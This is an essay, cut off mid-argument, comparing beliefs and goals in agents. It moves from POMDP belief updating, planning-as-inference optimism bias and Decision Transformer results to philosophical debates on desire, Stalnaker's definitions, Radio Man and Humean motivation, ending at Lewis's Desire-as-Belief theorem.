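Maria's credence is fixed in her tree, but agents usually learn things between actions. The standard model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought techniques for solving POMDPs from operations research into artificial intelligence.

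As *QMDP-Net* (2017) sets it out, a POMDP consists of possible states of the world, actions, observations and three functions. The transition function T gives the probability that an action will turn one state into another. The observation function Z gives the probability of each observation in each state. The reward function R gives the value of taking an action in a state. The agent can't see the state directly, so it keeps a belief b, a credence for each possible state. After taking action a and observing o, its new credence in a state s′ is:

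b′(s′) = η × Z(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over every state s that the world might have been in before the action, and it gives the predicted credence for each state the world might be in afterward. Multiplying by Z then raises the credence of states in which the observation was likely, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent chooses its actions to get the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

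Suppose Maria's credence that the room will be free is 0.5, and she can ask a receptionist, who gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Asking has no effect on the room, so the prediction step leaves both states at 0.5. If the receptionist says "free", Maria calculates 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for the room being free and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for it being occupied, then rescales these to 0.95 and 0.05. She is now in the first case in the table and should turn up. If the receptionist says "occupied", her credence that the room will be free falls to 0.05, and she should book.

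She can also work out whether to ask. Half the time she will hear "free" and turn up, which is worth 9.5, and half the time she will book, which is worth 9. Asking therefore gives her an average of 9.25, compared with 9 for booking without asking, so it is worthwhile if the asking itself takes away less than 0.25. If the meeting is worth 40, she should book whatever the receptionist says, so there is no point in asking. What she wants affects how much the information is worth to her, but not how it changes her credences.

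The rule for updating beliefs and the reward function are defined independently of each other. The problem can be rewritten so that the agent plans over its own belief states instead of states of the world. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) does this for robots, and derives the reward for a belief state from the original reward function. This reward combines the planner's current credences and its goals in one number, but the two are still specified separately.

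Some planners do have goals about their own beliefs. *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification* (2021) uses rewards that depend on the belief itself, such as a reward for gaining information. This is like wanting to know whether the room is free, rather than wanting to believe that it is. A planner could instead have a reward proportional to its credence that the room is free. As long as it updates by the rule above, asking the receptionist would not raise its expected reward. Its credence would be equally likely to rise to 0.95 or fall to 0.05, so on average it would stay at 0.5. To raise that average, the planner would have to make the room more likely to be free.

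A working planner built as a POMDP can use both goals and beliefs and treat them differently at every step. This answers one version of the suspicion that the two differ only in name. It isn't evidence that human minds work this way, because a POMDP is a design for an agent.

### Cases that blur the two roles

The farmer who wants rain can't secure it. In a decision tree, we can represent his desire by adding the same amount to every outcome in which it rains. If nothing he does affects the chance of rain, this raises the score of all his options equally, so the desire doesn't change his choice. We can describe its role only by what it would lead him to do if he thought he could influence the weather. Beliefs can also go unused. Weatherson believes that Caesar had breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon, but he rarely makes a decision that depends on it. Beliefs and goals are therefore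 *disposed* to play their roles, but a particular one may never do so.

Beliefs that are true because of one's own plans raise a different problem. Once Maria has booked the room, she believes that it will be free and relies on this when she sends out invitations. The belief is true because she wanted the room to be free, but she can't use it to decide whether to book. If she reasoned that the room would be free because she was going to book it, and that she therefore needn't book, she would talk herself out of the action that made her premise true. A POMDP avoids this because its transition function gives a separate forecast for each action. Maria can use the belief that the room will be free *if she books it* to make her decision, and form the belief that it *will* be free afterwards.

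Self-fulfilling confidence is harder to deal with. Imagine a speaker whose talk has a 90 per cent chance of going well if her credence that it will is 0.9, and a 30 per cent chance if it is 0.3. Either credence would be accurate if she had it, so she can't choose between them on the evidence. Her desire for a good talk gives her a reason to prefer the higher one, and adopting it is a way of securing what she wants. In the discussion under Ngo's essay on goal models, one reader accepted that people choose self-fulfilling identities and asked what makes some preferable to others. One reply was that people prefer identities that fit the ones they already have, which ultimately come from what the brain rewarded in the past.

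A standard POMDP can't represent the speaker, because its transition probabilities depend on the state and the action but not on the agent's credences. To include her, we would need to make her confidence part of the state and add an action that raises it, such as rehearsing in front of friends. She could then compare the options in the usual way. The case shows that a desire can sometimes be a good reason to acquire a belief without making the belief inaccurate. This only works if confidence makes success more likely, and Maria's confidence has no effect on whether the room is empty.

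Subgoals depend on beliefs but work as goals. A commenter on Ngo's essay describes someone who wants to see his family, so he wants to go to Chicago, and so he wants to book a flight. He treats each of these the way Demski says people treat what they want. If the first flight is full, for example, he looks for another. But if he learns that his family will be in Boston that week, he will stop wanting to go to Chicago, though he still wants to see them. The commenter adds that trouble with a lower step can also make a person reconsider a higher one.

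Maria's wish to have a booking is a subgoal too. The booking is worth (1 − p)v to her, before she subtracts its cost. If the meeting's value v is 10, the booking is worth 5 when her credence p is 0.5, but only 0.5 when p is 0.95. A remark from the receptionist can therefore remove her reason for wanting it. A POMDP can represent a subgoal through the *value* of a state, without an entry in the reward function. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, so it depends on the transition probabilities as well as the rewards.

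The connection between goals and subgoals is also a standard of rationality. Weatherson quotes Mark Schroeder's principle that something has gone wrong with a person who intends to do something, clearly believes that a further step is necessary for it, and still doesn't intend to take that step. Weatherson points out that the principle would be false if "believes" included best guesses. A traveller who merely guesses that flying is the only way to get to Chicago isn't making a mistake if he looks up the trains first.

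### When wanting changes the forecast

If a planner's goals could directly alter its credences, it might rate bad outcomes as unlikely because they are bad, much as people do in wishful thinking. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows how otherwise attractive mathematics can produce the same fault in a planner.

Planning can be treated as a question about probability. We add an imaginary observation, "success", and make its probability proportional to e^u, where u is the utility of the outcome and e is about 2.72. We then assume that success has occurred and ask which actions probably led to it. This works well when each action has only one possible outcome, because the plans with the highest utility are then the most probable. But if the outcome also depends on chance, assuming success changes the planner's estimate of how lucky it was as well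 as its estimate of what it did.

Suppose a planner of this kind has Maria's problem, with a credence of 0.5 that the room is free and a meeting worth 10. It weights the outcome in which the room is free e^10, or about 22,000, times as heavily as the one in which the room is occupied. Assuming that it turns up and succeeds, the planner therefore puts the chance that the room is occupied at about 1 in 22,000. It scores an action by the logarithm of the average of e^u, which is about 9.3 for turning up and 9 for booking, so it favours turning up even though the expected utilities are 5 and 9. It also assigns almost no value to asking the café to hold a table.

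The faulty planner doesn't become more careful when more is at stake. Maria should turn up only if her credence is above 0.9 when the meeting is worth 10, and above 0.975 when it is worth 40. The faulty planner prefers turning up in both cases if its credence is above about 0.37. That figure depends on the unit in which we measure utility, though the choice of unit wouldn't affect a planner that maximises expected utility. On any scale, the faulty planner's forecast gives less weight to failure as the meeting becomes more valuable.

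Levine explains the fault by saying that the agent in effect assumes it can control the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, though with a penalty for doing so. In our terms, it relies on the luck it would like to secure. He fixes this by keeping the probabilities of events, given each action, at their true values and letting the assumption of success change only the choice of actions. The scores are then averages of utility again, apart from a bonus for keeping actions varied, and booking scores highest.

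Others have since described the same fault. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also proposes the same remedy. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) finds that one way of simplifying the calculation biases the predicted transitions towards high-value states. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, showed that earlier methods of treating planning as inference are adequate only when chance plays a small part.

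Some AI agents learn in a way that has a similar effect. A Decision Transformer learns from records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it as an agent, one sets a high reward as the target and lets it take the action it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests this approach on a gambling problem with a safe action that always pays 1. One of the gambles sometimes pays 1 too, but it loses 2.5 on average. Of the records that ended with a reward of 1, a third came from this gamble, so an agent with a target of 1 chooses it a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the records that meet the target leave out all the times the gamble failed.

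On the gambling problem, this kind of agent scored an average of −0.02, where the best possible score was 1. It also scored only 0.57 at the puzzle game 2048 and 0.8 at Connect Four against an opponent who played partly at random. Paster and colleagues then grouped the records so that the groups carried no information about luck, and gave the agent a group's average reward as its target. The scores rose to 1.0 on the gambling problem, 0.81 at 2048 and 0.99 at Connect Four. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) takes a similar approach, and warns that a summary of the future is a poor guide if it includes chance events that the agent can't reproduce.

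Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favourable account of imitating successes. He proves that an agent that copies the actions from its successful attempts, in the proportions in which they occurred, never becomes less likely to succeed. When the method fails, the agent's behaviour barely changes. For example, an agent that chooses equally often between options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time raises its success rate from 50 to only 50.005 per cent. This is compatible with the gambling result, because Russo's guarantee covers only the chance of success, not how bad the failures are. The gambling agent treats a reward of exactly 1 as success, and it can become more likely to get that reward while still losing heavily when it doesn't. Russo also warns that a reward target used in place of the true objective can conflict with it.

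A planner can also overlook bad outcomes without any influence from its goals. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that use a learned model of the world to predict the effects of their actions. Because of how the model learns, it predicts the average of the possible futures. If a robot might either cross safely or fall, the average matches neither future and shows no fall. The solution was to leave the model unchanged and change how the planner scores plans so that it accounts for outcomes it can't undo. Across nine tasks, this planner had the highest average success rate.

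Similarly, *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video model that had to predict what would happen when a robot tried to lift a milk carton. In the real recording the lift failed, but the model produced a video of a clean lift. The paper's explanation is that the model had mostly seen successful attempts in training, so it had learned to expect success.

We can distinguish this kind of optimism from Levine's by changing the goal but not the evidence. If the meeting becomes worth 40 instead of 10, Levine's uncorrected planner lowers its estimated probability that the room is occupied from about 1 in 22,000 to less than 1 in 200 quadrillion. But the video model would show the robot lifting the carton whether or not anyone wanted the milk.

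## Whether a goal is closer to action than a belief

Worley suggested that people notice goals through signals that go out to the muscles, while beliefs stay inside, and Demski replied that neither state is closer to action. "Closer" could mean that no action happens without the state, that the state comes last in the chain of causes before the movement, that its function is to produce action, or that someone who knows about it can predict what the agent will do. A state can be closer in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a car won't move without fuel, but the driver's foot on the pedal comes later in the chain, and an onlooker can't use either to predict where the car is going.

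Demski's remarks contain an argument that we can set out in steps:

1. If we change either an agent's goal or her belief and hold the other fixed, her action can change.
2. Either state can be idle. People have nearly impossible goals that they never act on, and beliefs about distant things that make no difference to their day.
3. Either can be the immediate trigger of an action. Demski's examples were a jump scare, which seems closest to a belief, and deciding to move a hand, which is more like a goal.
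4. So neither is closer to action by default.

Demski granted that both examples of triggers have complications. The premises also leave out function, so they could all be true even if goals had a function that beliefs lack.

### Whether action needs both

The umbrella example supports the first premise. The woman leaves her umbrella at home if her credence in rain falls far enough, and also if she stops minding the rain. But this doesn't show that every action needs both states. McGinn, in *Belief, Desire, and Action*, argues that philosophers have generalised too quickly from cases like hers, in which someone uses a tool to get something. A man who wants to flex his index finger can do so without believing that tightening certain muscles in his forearm would be a good way to do it. McGinn says the same about swallowing, walking and adding two numbers in one's head. Even the woman has to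 close her fingers around the umbrella's handle, and she probably has no belief about how to do that.

If McGinn is right, some actions need a goal but no means-end belief. The man might still need another kind of belief. On Davidson's account, a reason for an action includes the belief that the action is of a kind the agent favours, so the man would only need to believe that he is flexing his finger. This belief may simply accompany the movement rather than help to produce it. A man who thought his finger was in a splint probably wouldn't try to flex it, but that only shows that a contrary belief can prevent the action. If being closer to action means being needed for it, goals therefore have a small advantage over beliefs, but only for movements that people make without using any means.

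McGinn also describes an action without a desire. A woman's upbringing has convinced her that she wants to be a doctor, although she really wants to sing opera, and she applies to medical school because of this false belief. In the broad sense of "goal", however, she has the goal of getting into medical school, since she fills in the forms, prepares for the interview and may apply again if she fails. McGinn accepts that she views applying favourably, and that whether she has a desire to apply depends on how widely we use the word "desire". The case doesn't settle whether a moral belief could move a person with no desire at all, as some philosophers think.

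### Goals and beliefs that do nothing

The premise about idle states is hard to assess because, on the most common theory, a desire is a disposition to act. Philosophers have tested that theory with desires that acting on them would frustrate. *Are there passive desires?* (Wall 2009) discusses a parent who wants her child to pass exams without help. If this desire disposed the parent to bring about what she wants, she would be disposed to interfere, which would prevent it.

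Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker answer a similar example in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017). In the example, a candidate wants a committee to choose him without any intervention on his part. Döring and Eker point out that this desire does affect what he does, because it disposes him to leave the committee alone. If he heard that a well-connected uncle was about to make phone calls on his behalf, the candidate would ask him not to.

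Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are a more extreme case. They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who care a great deal about the weather but can't do anything, even direct their own thoughts. Strawson holds that they have desires without any disposition to act. Döring and Eker disagree, and imagine a Weather Watcher called Wendy who longs for snow and dislikes rain. If she could picture things at will, and thought that picturing weather would bring it, she would picture snow and not rain. They conclude that she has a disposition that can never show itself. However, they would call her attitude a wish, because she knows that nothing she could do would help.

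Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns against making the conditions for a disposition this broad. We can always say that someone with a desire would bring about what she wants if she could, so every desire would automatically count as a disposition to act. This seems a fair objection to Wendy's case, since what she would do with quite different powers doesn't bring her any closer to doing something now.

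Goals and beliefs are often idle because the person lacks a relevant state of the other kind. The farmer's desire for rain leads to no action because he has no belief about how to make it rain. If he came to believe that cloud seeding works, he might hire a plane. A woman's belief that Neptune has rings doesn't affect what she does until she enters a quiz and wants to win. We should expect this pattern if goals and beliefs produce action together.

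### What sets an action off

Being startled by a jump scare is a poor example of a belief triggering an action. In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Charles Darwin described putting his face close to the thick glass in front of a puff adder at the zoo, determined not to start back if it struck. When it did, he jumped back a yard or two. He knew the glass was there and wanted to stay still, so the jump went against both his belief and his goal. Döring and Eker don't count involuntary reflexes as intentional actions, because people don't perform them for a purpose. If so, a startle isn't an intentional action, and it needn't involve a belief either. The response that follows a startle may be an action, as when someone watching a horror film covers her eyes because she expects another shock.

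Law gives a better example. If you learned that the building you were in was on fire, you would immediately want to leave, warn others and call the fire service. Humeans accept that a belief can motivate someone this quickly, but say that a separate desire must also be present. Here that is presumably the desire to go on living, which most people have for years without thinking about it. Döring and Eker call this a standing desire, one that a person keeps even in dreamless sleep. It helps to explain why people leave when they learn of the fire, but they already had this desire before their belief changed.

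The belief can also come first and the desire later. Döring and Eker describe someone walking home who sees a woman with two daughters. They remind him of his nieces, who live abroad, and he suddenly feels a strong desire to be with them. He already knew where they lived and how to get there, but the new desire makes him start working out how long the flight would take. This is a clearer example of a desire prompting thought than deciding to move a hand, because a person who decides has formed an intention, which is more than a desire and is probably the mental state closest to action.

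Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits both cases. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect and not some other. When people hear about a fire, the news is the trigger and their wish to live is part of the structure. For the man who misses his nieces, the desire is the trigger and his beliefs about where they live are part of the structure.

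Dretske himself used the distinction for a different purpose, to explain how facts about what a mental state represents could be structuring causes of behaviour, even though biological events trigger that behaviour. Critics objected that he had explained only why one *type* of state causes one type of movement, not how a state's content matters on a particular occasion. In *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), Carrie Figdor tries to extend his approach to answer them. The critics' objection applies equally to the news of the fire and the sudden desire to see the nieces, so it gives no reason to think that either kind of state is the usual trigger.

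A defender of goals could plausibly say that the news of the fire first creates a new goal, to get out, which comes between the belief and the movement. But this goal doesn't determine which way anyone goes until it combines with a belief about where the stairs are. If a woman reaches the stairwell door and finds it hot, she forms a new belief and turns back. Goals and beliefs alternate as she moves along the corridor, and which one came last depends on the moment we look at.

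Theories of desire also differ on this point. On some views, a desire is an event that starts a person thinking about means and then acting. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* contrasts these with Richard Brandt's view that a desire is a disposition activated by a thought. The man who misses his nieces fits the first description, and people who hear about a fire fit Brandt's. Both kinds of case are common, so neither goals nor beliefs are always the last step before action.

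### Defining each state by the other

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker defined desire and belief symmetrically, as dispositions to act. A person desires P if she is disposed to do things that would probably bring P about, supposing her beliefs were true. She believes P if she is disposed to do things that would probably get her what she wants, supposing P and the rest of her beliefs were true.

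Suppose the woman takes an umbrella without noticing that it has a hole. The umbrella won't keep her dry, but it would if her beliefs were true, so taking it fits a desire to stay dry. The same action fits the belief that it will rain, because taking an umbrella would help her get what she wants if it rained and her other beliefs were true. On these definitions, both states are dispositions to act, and neither is more directly connected to action.

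Each definition also mentions the other kind of state. Philosophers call this holism about belief and desire, meaning that a person's behaviour doesn't reveal any one of her beliefs or desires unless we assume something about the rest. Holism was a serious problem for mid-twentieth-century behaviourists, who hoped to define mental states in terms of behaviour alone. A behaviourist might say that believing it will rain is a disposition to carry an umbrella, bring in the washing and so on. Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, both published in 1957, showed why such definitions fail. Someone who enjoys getting wet and doesn't care about her washing can expect rain and do none of these things. The behaviourist can add "if she wants to stay dry", but then the definition of a belief mentions a desire. A definition of that desire must in turn mention beliefs, so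 neither state can be defined by behaviour alone.

Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, report an example from Bernard Williams. If a man walks onto a bridge with determined steps, we can say he believes the bridge is safe, assuming he wants to avoid drowning. A man who wanted to drown, and thought the bridge was about to collapse, might walk just as firmly. A way of walking can express the belief that a bridge is safe only if the walker has certain desires.

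Stalnaker avoids the behaviourist's mistake by defining belief and desire in terms of each other. But we can't use his definitions to work out what someone believes or wants without other information, such as what she has seen. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett describes belief, desire and behaviour as a triangle, based on the idea that a thinking system does what it thinks will bring about what it wants. We usually need to know both the belief and the desire to predict the behaviour.

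Beliefs, like goals, let us predict some of what a person will do. If a woman is determined to be in Chicago by Friday and her flight is cancelled, we can predict that she will find another way to get there, even if we don't know her route, as long as most of her beliefs are true. If she thinks a bridge is closed, we can predict that she will avoid it wherever she is going, as long as she wants to arrive.

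Whether a goal or a belief seems more informative depends on what we can take for granted. Nearly everyone wants to escape from a burning building, so to predict who will run, it helps most to know who has heard about the fire. In an office where everyone knows where the coffee machine is, it helps most to know who wants coffee. Neither a goal nor a belief is enough to predict action by itself, and neither is the better guide in general.

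### The motor and the map

The most persuasive case for saying that goals are closer to action than beliefs are is based on function. On a traditional picture, desire drives action and belief guides it. Lauria and Deonna think that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desire is essentially a motivational state, a view they call the main dogma about desire. If this view is correct, the function of desire is to produce action, while belief has a different function.

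Glüer and Wikforss emphasise that beliefs give people reasons for further beliefs as well as for actions. For example, a historian who finds a tax record may conclude that a village was larger than anyone had thought, even if nobody will ever act on this. She may have looked at the record because she wanted to know about the village, but that desire doesn't determine what she concludes. She could reach the same conclusion even if she had hoped that the village was small.

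A problem for Stalnaker's definition of belief is that imagining and assuming may also satisfy it. Glüer and Wikforss explain that David Velleman similarly defines accepting a proposition as being disposed to behave in ways that would be desirable if it were true. Velleman thinks that imagining and assuming fit this definition as well as believing. A child who pretends to be an elephant may treat a chair as a pail of water and "drink" from it, and Velleman thinks her imagining moves her much as a belief would. Glüer and Wikforss reply that people seldom act on what they imagine, and that when they do, they probably want to act it out. They also think a good account of belief should include its role in reasoning about what is true. If they are right, a disposition to act is only part of what a belief is.

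Desires may also do more than produce action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game. Her desire draws her attention to news about the game and to people discussing it. Timothy Schroeder goes further and argues that a desire is a state that drives a kind of unconscious learning from rewards, so its effects on action are not essential to it. On this view, a creature that couldn't move could still have desires. Goals are therefore closer to action in function than beliefs are only if a theory of desire like the traditional one is correct.

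It is easier to defend the more limited claim that a goal is closer than a belief to a particular *outcome*. On Papineau's biological theory, desires, unlike beliefs, have results of their own to produce. The woman's goal of staying dry succeeds only if she stays dry, while her belief that it will rain could help her to stay dry, save water in the garden or win a bet.

The woman's goal and her beliefs both help determine which movements she makes, but her muscles supply the force that lifts the umbrella. Similarly, neither the destination nor the map in an automatic pilot supplies any power, and the engine would be just as strong with a different destination.

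### Radio Man and the nervous server

Two well-known cases suggest that a disposition to act isn't enough to make a desire. If desires were just dispositions to act, nothing could be closer to action than a desire.

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else, and the disposition serves no further purpose. Philosophers call this character Radio Man. Quinn thought such a state might cause him to turn on a radio but that it "does not make the act sensible". He wasn't sure whether to call it a desire.

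Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue that Radio Man has no desire to turn on radios. They stress that his behaviour is not a mere reflex, since he will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. His state therefore combines with his beliefs in the way Stalnaker's definition requires. But if he asked himself why he was turning on radios, he would find nothing to be said for it, so Smithies and Weiss conclude that he has no reason to do it. They also hold that any desire that doesn't rest on other beliefs or desires gives a person some reason to act, which implies that his state is not a desire. In their view, a desire would require a disposition to feel attracted to turning on radios, which he lacks.

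Someone could accept that Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios and still say that he wants to, because some desires may give us no reason to satisfy them. Smithies and Weiss reject this because they think that desires, as we ordinarily understand them, give reasons as well as cause actions. But they also recognise a wider category of motivational states that combine with representations of the world to produce behaviour. That category is close to the broad sense of "goal", so Radio Man may well have a goal even if they are right that he has no desire.

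In Graham Oddie's version of the story, also in *The Nature of Desire*, a demon has planted a chip in Radio Man's brain, and he keeps turning on radios although he has tried to stop. Oddie compares this to blushing. A blog post, *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), objects that the chip takes over his muscles, so that reaching for the radio is more like a heartbeat than an action. If so, this version can't be a counterexample to Stalnaker, whose definition is about dispositions to *act*.

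We can tell the versions apart by supposing that the radio's batteries are dead. If Radio Man goes out to buy new ones, he is treating having the radio on as something to achieve by whatever means he thinks will work. If he only presses the switch again and again, it is hard to see why we should call his state a goal.

The same test helps with Stampe's tennis player, whose nerves make him serve in the way he believes will cause a double fault. He is a counterexample to the repaired action-based definition of desire because his belief helps produce that serve even though he has no desire to double-fault.

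But that definition requires a disposition to take *whatever* actions the person thinks are likely to bring the result about. If the player learned that stepping on the baseline would also count as a fault, he would presumably take care not to step on it. He is disposed to lose the point in only one way, so on a strict reading he doesn't satisfy the definition. Stampe could reply with a player whose nerves make him double fault by every means he can think of. We might then wonder whether part of this player wants to lose. If we are still sure that he doesn't, we need something like Millikan and Papineau's appeal to purpose to explain why.

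Two cases count against Worley's suggestion that people recognise goals by the signals that usually produce movement. A chip that operates a man's muscles and a nervous twitch of the racket arm are both as close to movement as a cause could be, and that closeness is a reason to doubt that either is a goal. A man who goes out for batteries, by contrast, has to find a shop first, and what he does on the way depends on where he thinks the shops are.

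## Whether a belief about what is good can replace a desire

The man who found no milk in his fridge may never drink milk and may prefer to stay at home, but still go to the shop because he believes he ought to have some ready for his guests. According to the Humean theory of motivation, this belief can't motivate him by itself. He must also have a desire, such as to please his guests or to do what he ought. Anti-Humeans think that such a belief can motivate him without a separate desire, or that it can produce the desire he needs.

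### Smith's argument

The best-known modern argument for the Humean theory comes from Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, and Smith gave it again in *The Moral Problem*. It concerns motivating reasons, the states of mind that explain an action. Normative reasons, by contrast, are considerations that count in favour of acting. If the guests have cancelled without telling the man, he has no good reason to go out, but he still has a motivating reason. The argument runs roughly as follows:

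1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. Beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit.
3. This is a difference in functional role: a belief tends to give way to a contrary perception, while a desire tends to last and to dispose the person to satisfy it.
4. No state has both directions of fit.
5. To have a goal is to be in a state with the role that premise 3 gives to desire.
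6. So a motivating reason always includes a desire.

The first premise looks safe, because we can hardly describe an intentional action without mentioning something the agent is trying to do. Rosalind Hursthouse proposed exceptions in which people act from strong emotion. For example, someone might tear up a photograph of a person she hates, on purpose but not for the sake of anything else. A Humean can answer that her goal is simply to tear up the photograph, since a goal needn't serve a further goal.

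Kim Frost objected to the second premise in 2014. He argued that nobody has found a single relation of "fitting" that runs symmetrically in two directions, because the idea that the world should change to suit our desires is only a figure of speech. This objection probably doesn't defeat Smith's argument, which requires beliefs and desires to differ but doesn't require the difference to be symmetrical.

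The third premise faces the counterexamples already discussed, such as the driver who sees a false puddle and the fan who drops a losing team. Another counterexample challenges the premise's claim that desires dispose people to act. Steven Swartzer discusses two patients with depression who reported wanting to do certain things but having no motivation to do them. Humeans reply that being unable to act on a desire is different from having no motivation to act on it. The patients may have had some motivation that was too weak for them to notice.

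That reply makes the Humean theory harder to test. If motivation can be too faint to notice, people's reports of having a desire but no motivation can't count against the theory. If people can also act on desires they are unaware of, neither can their reports of having motivation but no desire.

Most anti-Humeans would dispute the fifth premise. They can agree that the man with the empty fridge has the goal of getting milk, but still ask whether his belief that he ought to get some could serve as that goal or be its only source. Philip Pettit objected in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had not made clear the central issue between the two sides, and that Smith's arguments did not settle it.

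### Desires that come from beliefs

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that a desire accompanies every intentional action. But he distinguished desires that come over us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which we reach by thinking about reasons. Suppose a woman buys a winter coat in an August sale because she knows she will be cold in January. She wants the coat, but on Nagel's view her recognition that she will need it explains both the desire and the purchase. We can infer the desire from the fact that her reasons moved her, so mentioning it adds nothing to the explanation.

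Smith's conclusion is compatible with this. He argued that a desire is always part of what motivates an action, and the woman does have one, wherever it came from. To disagree with Nagel, a Humean must also claim that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one. In this case the old desire would presumably be a lasting wish not to be cold. Much of the later debate is about this claim, which Smith's argument doesn't support.

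A Humean can also reject Hume's view that reason can't criticise desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) asks what makes intrinsic desires, those for things in themselves, open to reasoned criticism. He rejects his 1994 answer and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

John McDowell's challenge concerns people who seem to share a belief but act differently. Suppose two guests at a party notice a newcomer standing alone, and only the first goes over to talk to him. A Humean would say that the guests have the same belief but different desires. McDowell would say that the second guest doesn't see the situation quite as the first does, and that anyone who fully shared the first guest's view would be moved as she was. On this view, saying that she also wanted to help only acknowledges that she was moved.

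A Humean will suspect that this special way of seeing already includes a desire. If the kind guest became depressed, she might describe the newcomer's loneliness as accurately as before but no longer care. McDowell could answer that her view of the situation had become clouded, but he would need evidence of this other than her failure to act.

T. M. Scanlon goes further than Nagel. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that a belief about reasons can move someone to act without anything else to motivate them. Scanlon also thinks that much of what we call desire is a way of having one's attention drawn to apparent reasons, which would make even a craving more like a belief than a bare impulse. In his example, he wants a new computer and keeps reading the advertisements. The features of each new model keep striking him as reasons to buy it, although he judges on reflection that he has no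 reason to.

### States that would be both

Some anti-Humeans propose that a moral conviction is a single state that is both a belief and a desire. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires". Smith argued that they are impossible, because when a person with a besire that p sees that not-p, the besire would have to tend both to disappear, as a belief would, and to last, as a desire would.

Danielle Bromwich replied in 2010 that a besire could have two contents. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. The belief also disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong, so the two tendencies don't conflict. This seems to be a good answer to the charge of incoherence. It should also work on Archer's account of direction of fit, on which beliefs can serve as premises and desires can't. "Adultery is wrong" can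 be a premise even if the same state also serves as the resolution "Be faithful".

Smith has another argument against besires. If a moral belief and the matching desire were one state, nobody could lose one and keep the other, yet exhausted or depressed people seem to keep their moral beliefs and stop caring about them. A defender of besires can suggest, as Humeans do in reply to Swartzer, that the motivation is still there but too weak to notice. Because both sides can appeal to unnoticed motivation, cases of depression are unlikely to decide between them.

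Bromwich also argues that all beliefs motivate, since a person who believes something is disposed to say so when asked. If a tourist asks a woman whether the museum is open and she says yes, her belief that it is open seems to explain her answer. A Humean would add that she wants to be helpful, and point out that a surly passer-by with the same belief might say nothing. Bromwich could reply that only the passer-by's silence needs a special explanation, such as a wish to be left alone. They would then disagree about whether a willingness to answer questions is a desire or part of what it is to believe something.

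### Desires that work unnoticed

Many anti-Humean examples rely on what people think about when they deliberate. On his way to the shop, the man thinks about his guests and their tea, not about his desires. In a 1990 article, Pettit and Smith accepted this but denied that it counts against the Humean theory. A desire can be in the background of a decision, where it helps to cause the action, without being one of the considerations the agent weighs.

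Smith gave an example of a desire that the person who has it would deny. Every day John goes out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand with mirrors behind the counter, though he passes others that sell the same paper at the same price. He would indignantly deny that he goes there to look at himself, but if the owner took down the mirrors, John would switch to a stand on his way to work. We have good evidence of a desire that John doesn't notice, because we can say what would change his behaviour. It would be less convincing to credit someone with a hidden desire merely because the theory requires one.

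Neil Sinhababu has tried to provide such evidence for cases of deliberation. He considers Stephen Darwall's example of Roberta, a student from a comfortable home who sees a film about the suffering of textile workers. She is shocked, thinks about what she could do, and decides to spend a few hours a week promoting a boycott. Darwall held that her reflection gives her a new motive that doesn't come from any earlier desire.

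Sinhababu thinks that Roberta already wanted people not to suffer. On his account, desires not only move us but also direct our attention to things connected with what we want, make us pleased or upset when we think about getting it or not getting it, and grow stronger when we picture their objects vividly. Roberta's shock, her absorption in the workers' troubles and the effect of seeing them on film are what we should expect if the film aroused a desire she already had. An anti-Humean can reply that we should expect the same attention and feeling if the desire were new. Her reactions are therefore consistent with both Sinhababu's account and Darwall's.

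When both accounts fit the facts, Humeans often argue that theirs is simpler because it explains deliberation with only beliefs and desires, without giving beliefs special powers. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) reconstructs this argument and finds several problems with it. Appealing to simplicity is also risky for Humeans, because a theory that reduced desires to beliefs would be even simpler.

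### Lewis's theorem

David Lewis tried to show that one such reduction is inconsistent. In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, he defended the thesis that we are moved entirely by desire "against one sort of opponent", who holds that beliefs about what is good bring desires with them. He put this opponent's view into the terms of decision theory and called it Desire as Belief. According to this thesis, a rational person desires A exactly as much as she believes that A is good:

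V(A) = C(A is good)

V(A) is the desirability of A on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is the person's credence. Lewis published a simpler, four-step refutation in 1996.

1. If Desire as Belief is a requirement of rationality, it applies whatever credences a rational person has. It therefore applies both before and after she learns that A is true.
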